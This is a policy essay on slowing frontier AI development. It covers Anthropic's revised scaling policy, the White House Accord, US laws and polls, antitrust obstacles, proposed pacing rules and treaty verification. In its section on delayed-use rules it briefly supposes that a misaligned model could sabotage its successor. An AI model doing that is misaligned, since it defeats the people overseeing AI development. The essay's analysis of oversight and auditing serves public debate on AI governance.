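Anthropic loosened its main safety policy, but the government still penalised it the same week. Their dispute was about other limits, so the penalties do not show that officials punished or rewarded the change. People who favour regulation may trust the company less, but no public evidence settles whether they do.

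The record also does not show that staff left in large numbers. Reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September did not attribute it to the policy, and Anthropic has not published recruitment figures from before and after February.

The damage is clearest among people who follow AI safety closely. LessWrong lists eleven posts and comments that linked to Karnofsky's article in the first six weeks, including one titled "Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?", though not all of them are necessarily critical. This group is small, but Anthropic has recruited from it, and its members advise governments and run organisations that could review the company's risk reports. Habryka wrote that repeated disappointments had made it very hard to have anything but an adversarial relationship with Anthropic, though he thought Karnofsky's openness might help.

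Even there, Anthropic kept some trust after the change. Some critics said they would rather judge the company by what it does than by what it promises, and thought better of it for standing up to the Defense Department. Anyone who already expected Anthropic to drop the promise had little trust to lose in February. In the experiments on presidents, new information greatly reduced the penalty for breaking a promise, but Karnofsky says the lack of political support was not a recent discovery. Anthropic could therefore offer its closest observers only part of the excuse that worked best in those studies.

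### The change and the impression

Much of the harm that critics describe happened before February 2026. People took jobs at Anthropic, stopped criticising it or supported voluntary commitments because they believed it would pause. They would have done so even if the company had kept the policy for another year, and a later change would have misled more people. The change itself did a different kind of harm. Anthropic now has fewer rules that could make it stop, outsiders have no clear moment at which to demand that it stop, and rivals have a respectable precedent for dropping their own promises.

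Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression came from the first policy's firm wording as well as from careless employees. The policy's weakness was that the board could change it, and readers underestimated how far the board would go. Anthropic could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by stating next to the promise that it might not hold if rivals refused to follow, though this would have earned the company less praise in 2023.

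Anthropic also had a later chance to correct the record. Karnofsky began arguing for the new policy in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could already read early discussion of a similar change the month before. The public learned of it more than a year later. A company needs time to debate a policy before announcing a decision, but Anthropic did not need to keep describing the old promise as a firm public commitment while debating whether to withdraw it.

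## Would governments and voters accept the cost?

A government can impose a safety tax on every developer in its country, so that none of them loses ground to a domestic rival by bearing it. It can require developers to disclose their safety plans and accidents, to let outsiders audit their work, or to adopt particular safeguards, and it can limit the pace of development. The burden tends to grow in that order. A company can publish a plan or host auditors while it trains its next model, but a limit on pace makes it wait. The burden of safeguards varies most, since filters against weapons requests now add little, while security against theft by states could require a long pause.

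| What the government asks for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Laws in California and New York |
| Audits | White House Accord (voluntary) |
| Safeguards | EU AI Act; White House Accord (voluntary) |
| A limit on pace | A US bill to ban superintelligence (not passed) |

### What the laws require

The laws in California and New York mainly require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models against theft, though the EU postponed some of the act's other duties in 2026. None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance its AI.

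An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is the closest the US federal government has come to asking developers to delay releases. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order may delay a release only a little, since a developer can run its own final tests during the 30 days and can ignore the request.

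Much of the argument in Congress has been about who may regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A bipartisan House proposal would have overridden such laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a freeze of that length. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan had changed her position by November, and stricter state laws would now survive.

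### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
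- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties or limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in his model.

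The wording gives the companies a lot of discretion. The auditor judges whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single testing method. Two developers could therefore receive equally clean reports for very different levels of safety. The companies promised to fix the problems auditors find, but not to stop training in the meantime.

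In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this flexibility is a strength because developers can choose specialist auditors without waiting for a government to license them, and can change their controls as AI changes. It also suggests that, because the voluntary commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that broke them. Enforcement would be easier for a promise to have a board committee, which is simple to verify, than for a promise to have "robust" internal controls, which lawyers could dispute for years.

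The safety tax in the accord is probably small for the leading developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI already monitored their models and had promised outside evaluators permanent access two weeks before the accord. The signatories accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which would also bind developers that have not signed. Until then the steps are voluntary, and the companies have a mixed record of keeping the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

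### Do officials only require what developers already do?

Karnofsky's explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for why governments ask for so little is that the officials he has dealt with "care enormously" about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He therefore expects governments to be much more willing to require practices developers already follow than ones nobody follows yet, though he adds that this may not last.

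Most of the measures above fit his description. A dozen companies have published frameworks like Anthropic's RSP, and the state laws require published plans. The accord calls for monitoring and outside evaluation, which the two most safety-conscious signatories had already accepted. The June executive order was the one measure that might have delayed a release, but its waiting period was cut by two thirds before Trump signed it.

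A Utah bill, HB 286, suggests that even Karnofsky's expectation can be too optimistic. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Leading developers already published such plans, but the White House told the leader of the state Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had no opponents in a state House committee but died in the Senate.

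The administration may have objected to state regulation more than to its cost. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House complained of "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws, and Trump had signed an order against them in December 2025. Industry opposition doesn't always succeed at state level. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group asked him to veto it. The Utah bill's sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have had other reasons to prefer him. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back.

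If Karnofsky is broadly right, developers can make governments willing to require more by doing more themselves. The pauses of 2026 may have had this effect. Two leading companies have shown that they can stop some of their training for days or weeks after an incident and stay in business, so a law requiring such halts would now have a precedent. No developer has set a precedent for the delay of a year or more that formal guarantees would need.

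### Why Trump refused a slowdown

Speaking in Ireland the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation but did not say what kind. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he worried about losing the American lead over China and thought winning would itself help with the risks. A day later he called the danger "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also distrusted AI executives and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

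A smaller safety tax would overcome only some of these objections. A president who worries mainly about China might accept a delay if the United States stayed ahead or China delayed too, but one who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to accept even a short delay unless evidence convinces him that the danger is real.

A plausible answer to Trump's question about the executives' motives is that, in Gan's baseline, even purely selfish developers would welcome a common rule. But that baseline assumes a race carries a high chance of catastrophe, and Trump denies that it does.

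David Sacks, who had challenged developers to slow down without waiting for the government, also argued that they already face "massive product-liability exposure" if a product makes a truly damaging cyberattack possible. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to pay for safety, but it should work best when a court can trace the harm to one company and that company can afford the damages. A catastrophe might meet neither condition. Liability also doesn't remove a company's fear of losing customers during a delay.

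### How much delay does the China argument rule out?

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" rules out even a short delay. Amodei accepts a weaker version of the argument. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down any more, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

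On this version, the acceptable delay depends on the size of the lead and how quickly China could close it. A delay of a few weeks would fit within even Gan's shortest estimate, which is about four months for a country with a six-month lead. Formal guarantees would need a year or more, which would probably be too long unless China also slowed down. Because nobody knows the exact lead, a cautious government has reason to use only part of it.

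The United States could make room for a longer delay by slowing China's progress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress pushed that month for stricter controls on AI chip exports. If they worked, such controls would extend the US lead, but they would not by themselves slow AI development in the United States. A government that adopted them to win the race might not want to spend the extra time on safety.

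An agreement with China would weaken the argument more directly, but the administration has been wary of international rules. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) rejected global governance of AI. In September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. This is some progress, because they can use it to discuss limits, but it does not oblige either of them to slow down. Berkowitz saw no sign in China of the change of heart that American executives had shown that month.

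### What else would a slowdown cost?

Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would delay AI's benefits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, has a figure for the related cost of state AI laws. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding these laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster, or about $165 a year for each American over ten years.

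The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also a poor guide to the cost of limiting the pace of development, because businesses could keep adopting existing models while developers waited to train stronger ones. Many companies do not yet make full use of the models they can already buy.

Medicine is a harder case. If a stronger model would help researchers find a treatment, delaying the model by a year would leave patients without that treatment for a year longer, and some would die waiting. Society as a whole might still gain if the delay made a catastrophe less likely, but those patients would bear much more of the safety tax than everyone else. Supporters of a slower pace accept that it has downsides. Altman said that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs" but that he thought they were worth it, according to the Los Angeles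 Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He added that progress would still be rapid.

A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with them, objected to Amodei's proposal that leading companies agree on common standards and limits under an exemption from competition law. He argued that this would let a few powerful companies based in one country decide how fast everyone may go. If AI is as consequential as they claim, he wrote, its rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, worries that rules that differ from state to state burden small businesses most.

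Lawmakers can address Schruers's worry by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill both apply only above 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Utah bill would have kept its heaviest duties for developers that earn at least $500 million a year. Gomez's objection needs a different answer, because exempting small companies doesn't help if the large ones write the rules. That objection is a good reason for legislators to set any limit on pace themselves, in public, rather than leave it to an agreement among developers.

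### Do voters want AI to slow down?

Governments have heard demands for restraint from inside the industry as well as from the public. In July 2026, two months before the chief executives spoke up, employees pressed governments in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees who hold shares in their companies could lose money in a slowdown, so their support is better evidence of real concern than support from people with nothing at stake. But politicians can learn little from it about how ordinary voters feel.

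The best recent evidence on voters comes from two national polls. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and only 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were much more likely to say "too fast" (76%) than Republicans (54%). The margin of error was 2.9 points overall and larger for each party, so Republicans may be split almost evenly on whether the pace is too fast.

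CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults a week earlier. Most of them worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and the most common preference was to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). More people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, partly because they did not expect companies to manage it responsibly by themselves.

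The CBS News poll found that views on AI did not closely follow age or partisanship, but the AP-NORC poll found a 22-point gap between the parties and more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The difference may come from the questions, since CBS News was describing general optimism and pessimism about AI, while AP-NORC asked about its speed. A Republican can be pessimistic about AI and still not want to slow it down, for example because of China.

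### What would voters give up for it?

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents answered "too fast" when asked about the pace of AI. The question, as reported, did not mention lost growth, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead, so the result shows how people feel about the speed of AI, not what they would give up to reduce it. The majority would disappear if 22% of those who answered "too fast" changed their minds after hearing about these trade-offs.

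The two polls give some idea of how people might weigh China against safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But a majority also considered economic growth highly important, and a slowdown might reduce it. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

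CBS News asked about China more directly, and most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Most also expected AI to produce medical and scientific breakthroughs. The public therefore wants to slow down, stay ahead and receive the benefits. These wishes are compatible if the delay is shorter than the American lead and postpones the benefits only a little. A voter who holds all three could reasonably support a one-month pause and oppose a two-year one.

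A better poll would ask several groups about the same limit on AI and vary only the stated drawback. Pollsters might tell one group that new medical treatments would arrive a year later, tell another that China would take the lead, and mention no drawback to a third. They could also vary the length of the delay, because a question that mentions only "slowing down" groups people who would accept a week's delay with people who would accept a decade's.

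### Data centres and the new Congress

In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two issues. Someone who voted against a data centre because of electricity bills, water supplies or lost farmland may never have thought about catastrophic risk.

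Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These votes are stronger evidence than a poll that people will support limits on the industry, because they change what companies may build. They could also slow AI development a little, since developers need data centres to train their models. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggested restricting the industry's access to electricity and water as one way to slow development. But a company that cannot build in one county can look for another, and having less compute does not make a developer spend a larger share of it on safety.

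In the AP-NORC poll before the election, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies. The result doesn't show that voters chose them to slow AI down, though at least one new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, had called for a pause on AI development.

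The Democrats' new majorities are too small to impose a slowdown on an unwilling president. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Proposals with support in both parties include compulsory safety frameworks, "kill switches" that would let people shut a system down, and a ban on superintelligence. The safety frameworks have the best chance, because most leading developers already have one and Trump has signed an accord with similar terms. A binding limit on the pace of development would probably pass only if the president changed his mind or a serious incident turned many members of his party against him.

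## Which arrangements would make a large safety tax payable?

A developer that would refuse to bear a large safety tax alone might accept one that its rivals had to bear too. Arrangements range from one company's promise to a treaty between governments. Those that bind more parties reduce the incentive to race more, but they are harder to agree on and enforce.

### Promises that depend on rivals

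Some measures would help if every leading developer took them but would be costly and ineffective if only one did. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends that a developer promise to take such a measure if assured that the others will too, and that it explain what would count as assurance.

A developer that promises to pause only while its rival pauses stops the rival from exploiting its restraint. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each does best by racing while the other pauses. If one country makes this promise, the other can no longer race alone. It must choose between both pausing and both racing, and it prefers that both pause. This works only if each side can quickly see what the other is doing.

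OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published conditions about competitors, but these allow them to do less for safety and never require them to do more. In its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had built or released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It would first have to judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of the same year. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

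A condition protects restraint if it gives rivals a reason to be careful, and OpenAI's gives them only a weak one. A careless rival risks facing a less restrained OpenAI, but a careful rival gains nothing, because OpenAI has not promised to slow down in return. The condition does limit the damage by requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If two companies adopted the same condition, neither could use it to drop below the other. Both could still weaken their safeguards to just above the level of a third company without such a condition, unless OpenAI's test of overall risk prevented it.

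Google DeepMind's condition is closer to an excuse, because the company could cite almost any competitor's lapse to justify weakening its safeguards. It did not specify which rivals matter, what evidence would count or how far the safeguards could fall.

A better clause would name the rivals and the evidence, and commit the developer to slow down by a set deadline once the condition holds. Developers could still end up waiting for each other if, for example, three companies each promise to slow down only after the other two have. They can avoid this by making all three promises take effect on the day the last company signs.

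### Who can order a stop?

A conditional promise also needs someone with the power to carry it out. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, what would trigger that decision, and whether it would hold if competitors carried on. A good disclosure would name a person, give a starting date and include a number outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The developer should also show that it has used or tested the power to stop, or admit that it has not.

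They also want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. For example, if a hypothetical company built a new model every two months but needed four months to check each one, outsiders could see that its checking was falling behind.

A developer could publish all this within weeks, without permission and without revealing anything about its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues see it as a first step, to be followed by contracts that give an outsider the power to stop work, and then by law. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. On Toyota's production lines, for example, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. But the mechanisms that became well known are the ones that succeeded, so we can't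 tell from these fifty cases how often a first step failed.

Publication alone barely changes the incentive to race. It mainly makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that nobody was responsible. The practice could also spread through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and rivals would find it much easier to copy an organisation chart than to delay for a year.

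### Audits without a speed limit

Amodei (2026) proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, each involving more parties than the last. In the first, every leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the developer follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

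Audits may lead developers to spend more on safety, but they leave each one free to choose its speed. Gan estimates how much the extra spending could achieve by raising every developer's safety share in his model of three racing companies:

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on stronger models | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
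| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder. By Gan's formulas, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 46% if they spent 25% of compute on safety and kept research on stronger models at 50%. Racing harder brings it back to 54%, which cancels about a quarter of the gain. Most of the remaining difference from the common rule's 4% arises because the developers never slowed down.

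The model probably exaggerates how much harder developers would race. In the last row, safety and research use all the compute and leave none for customers. Gan's developers lose no revenue by doing this, because they earn nothing from customers while they develop. A real company would lose revenue that helps pay its bills. The model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor catches a dangerous system before it causes harm.

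Whether a company acts on what an auditor finds depends on the auditor's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to run compulsory tests before any release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests were not finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore provide little protection, however good its tests were.

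Auditors may also depend financially on the companies they audit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A fee that large gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, though it does not show that Accenture would hide a problem. The law could reduce this pressure by having a public body choose the auditor and collect the fee.

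Audits help developers bear a large safety tax mainly by making their other promises checkable. A developer has less chance to race in secret when evaluators can see its unreleased models.

### Why developers cannot simply agree

Amodei's second step is for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

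The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The companies would also have to consider private lawsuits and their directors' duties to shareholders.

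The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial antitrust protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating these activities as automatically illegal. Shared safety tests would fit this law fairly well, but a promise to do less research fits it badly, because Congress wrote the law to encourage companies to do more research together. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish a limit on the pace of research from an agreement on prices, but his model contains no prices, so it cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

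Even a conditional promise may carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that publicly invited a competitor to stop competing on price, even though the competitor had not agreed. But antitrust law does not stop a developer from slowing down on its own, so the law is a poor excuse for a company that has rejected that option for commercial reasons.

Critics have other reasons to dislike an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the industry's request for one as a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

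A government could set the limit instead, and the developers broadly accept this. Amodei wrote that regulating all leading US developers is the most effective method, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. OpenAI likewise argued in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that slow down to comply with it have not conspired to do so.

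In November 2026, Amodei outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, and control the pace of development more generally. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether.

### Four ways to set the pace

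The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the most detailed options. It suggests starting with the simplest rule and moving to better ones as the government learns to enforce them.

| Rule | What each developer must do | What an inspector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all compute to serve customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
| Compute floors | Spend at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on published safety research | How the company uses each part of its compute |
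| Delayed use | Do research only with AI models that are at least nine months old | Which models researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk of a permanent catastrophe below 1% a month | The risk itself |

A pause needs the least preparation, and the forecasters think the US government could order one now. Developers would keep their income from existing models, so a pause would cost them less than shutting their data centres. But they might prepare training data beforehand and restart training quickly afterwards, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The project treats a pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce a rule that lets training resume.

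Compute floors would leave 5% of compute for research on stronger models, a tenth of what Gan's racing developers use for it. The obvious way to cheat is to label research on stronger models as safety research, and an inspector would struggle to tell them apart. The project would therefore make developers publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its rivals could use for free. Full publication could also make the safety work worse, because a company might avoid testing its newest methods if it had to publish them. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety floor of 5% and raising it once the rules work.

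Delayed use is aimed at recursive self-improvement. A developer could still train and sell a new model, but could not use it to build the next one for nine months. This would give people outside the company time to learn what the model can do before it speeds up research. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development might accept this rule, because they would expect to lose little from it.

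Holding back only public releases would do much less than the delayed-use rule, because a company could still use its best model to build a stronger one, which the rule forbids. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

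The AI Futures Project likes the risk ceiling best in principle because it rewards developers for safety work. Under a ceiling, a company that makes its models safer may go faster once outside assessors agree that the danger has fallen, whereas the other rules would still make it wait. Accepting the safety tax therefore also helps the company compete, so it might choose a less efficient design that people can inspect more easily.

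The ceiling is also the hardest rule to enforce, because nobody can measure the risk directly. Several assessors would estimate it, and the government would take a weighted average. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile official could use high ones to punish a company. A compute floor gives officials less room for abuse because they can check compliance against records.

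A limit of 1% a month also allows a large total risk. If three developers each used their full allowance, the total probability of catastrophe would be about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total. The project expects less danger in the early months and acknowledges that its figure is enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

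All four rules need outside enforcement. If all developers slow down equally, their positions in the race stay the same, and a company that secretly speeds up gains as much as before. The project would therefore place auditors inside each company and punish violations.

### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

A government afraid of falling behind another country may want to limit delays to AI development as well as its risks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a government can promise both limits. In his scenario, the risk ceiling is close to 1% a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

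The answer depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all the company's compute and the rate of progress Gan assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take up to 12 more, so they have at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any rule.

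Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the normal path of development. This works because available compute doubles every six months. A developer that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so an eighth of it is enough to advance as fast as half would have allowed without the delay. The developer can use the rest for safety or to serve customers.

If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to fulfil both promises, the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. Few companies could survive two years without customers, so someone would have to finance them. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the least demanding version needs only 7.5 months of safety work before development starts, and customers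 lose 4.1% over five years.

The safety tax could be modest if a government moved early and the research went well. But a government has to write the rule before it knows how productive the research will be, so it must choose whether disappointing results would mean more danger or a longer delay. Fixed compute shares would keep development on schedule even if the danger rose, while a risk ceiling would limit the danger by delaying development for as long as necessary.

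### When another country keeps racing

The choice of rule also depends on what China does. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when models are most dangerous and can help most with safety research. It therefore objects that compute floors gain most of their time early. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a country whose rival keeps racing. In his model, delayed use and a cap on monthly risk both raise the total danger because they slow the leader most near the end. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

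The AI Futures Project still favours slowing AI development in the United States first. American models would improve more slowly, leaving Chinese companies with less to copy or steal, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. A slowdown could even lengthen that lead if developers used the time to secure their models.

A delay of more than about a year would require Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments. The AI Futures Project describes one version, Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and visit data centres. The project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

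Gan finds that such a pause becomes harder to sustain as it continues. A country that discovers cheating needs time to restart its own programme before the cheat gains a decisive lead. In his example, it has 12 months to do this at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme could use it to advance faster. Inspectors therefore have to catch cheating sooner, which costs more. Once the time available falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the necessary inspections cost more than a country gains from the pause.

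Requiring both countries to do verified safety research during the pause extends that limit to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need better terms than any of these. A limit on new chips would probably help by slowing the compute growth that shortens the response time. These figures depend on invented national payoffs, but the underlying problem would remain as long as compute kept growing.

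Cheap inspection methods are worth funding before anyone signs an agreement. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. The AI Futures Project also wants equipment that can show whether a data centre is training models or only running them. Such equipment cannot reveal undeclared data centres, so inspectors would still have to look for them.

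### What made other industries accept costly rules?

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments agreed to cut and later phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. By then American producers faced a possible national rule that would have left foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

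Substitutes made it affordable to phase out CFCs. They cost more to produce, so companies could not easily sell them while CFCs remained available. Once a rule bound every producer, a company that had developed substitutes could profit from the restriction. The Montreal Protocol also limited trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and from 1990 richer countries helped pay for poorer ones to switch, so countries had reasons to join and comply.

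AI developers would likewise benefit from a rule that covered their foreign rivals, and only a few companies make the advanced chips that a treaty could control. But no substitute yet gives customers the most capable AI without the danger. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas stronger models are central to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Cheaper ways of assuring that AI is safe might eventually play the role that substitutes played for CFCs, if they worked for the most powerful systems.

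The benefits of protecting the ozone layer were also much easier to demonstrate. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. In Gan's models, a developer or country that restrains itself alone may end up worse off. An agreement is therefore more necessary for AI than it was for the ozone layer, but the evidence to support one is weaker.

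The chemical industry also provides a less encouraging precedent. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies later adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that their trade association required its members to follow. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution of members and non-members. They found that members did not improve faster, and found evidence that they improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no explicit sanctions for companies that ignored its principles, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without following them.

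The study compares companies that chose to join with companies that did not, so it cannot prove that membership slowed anyone down. It is still a warning about the White House Accord, which also has no penalties. There are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical companies, which should make each one easier to watch. But King and Lenox could use emissions reports that US law required factories to file, and no comparable public figures show how fast each AI developer is moving or how much danger it creates.

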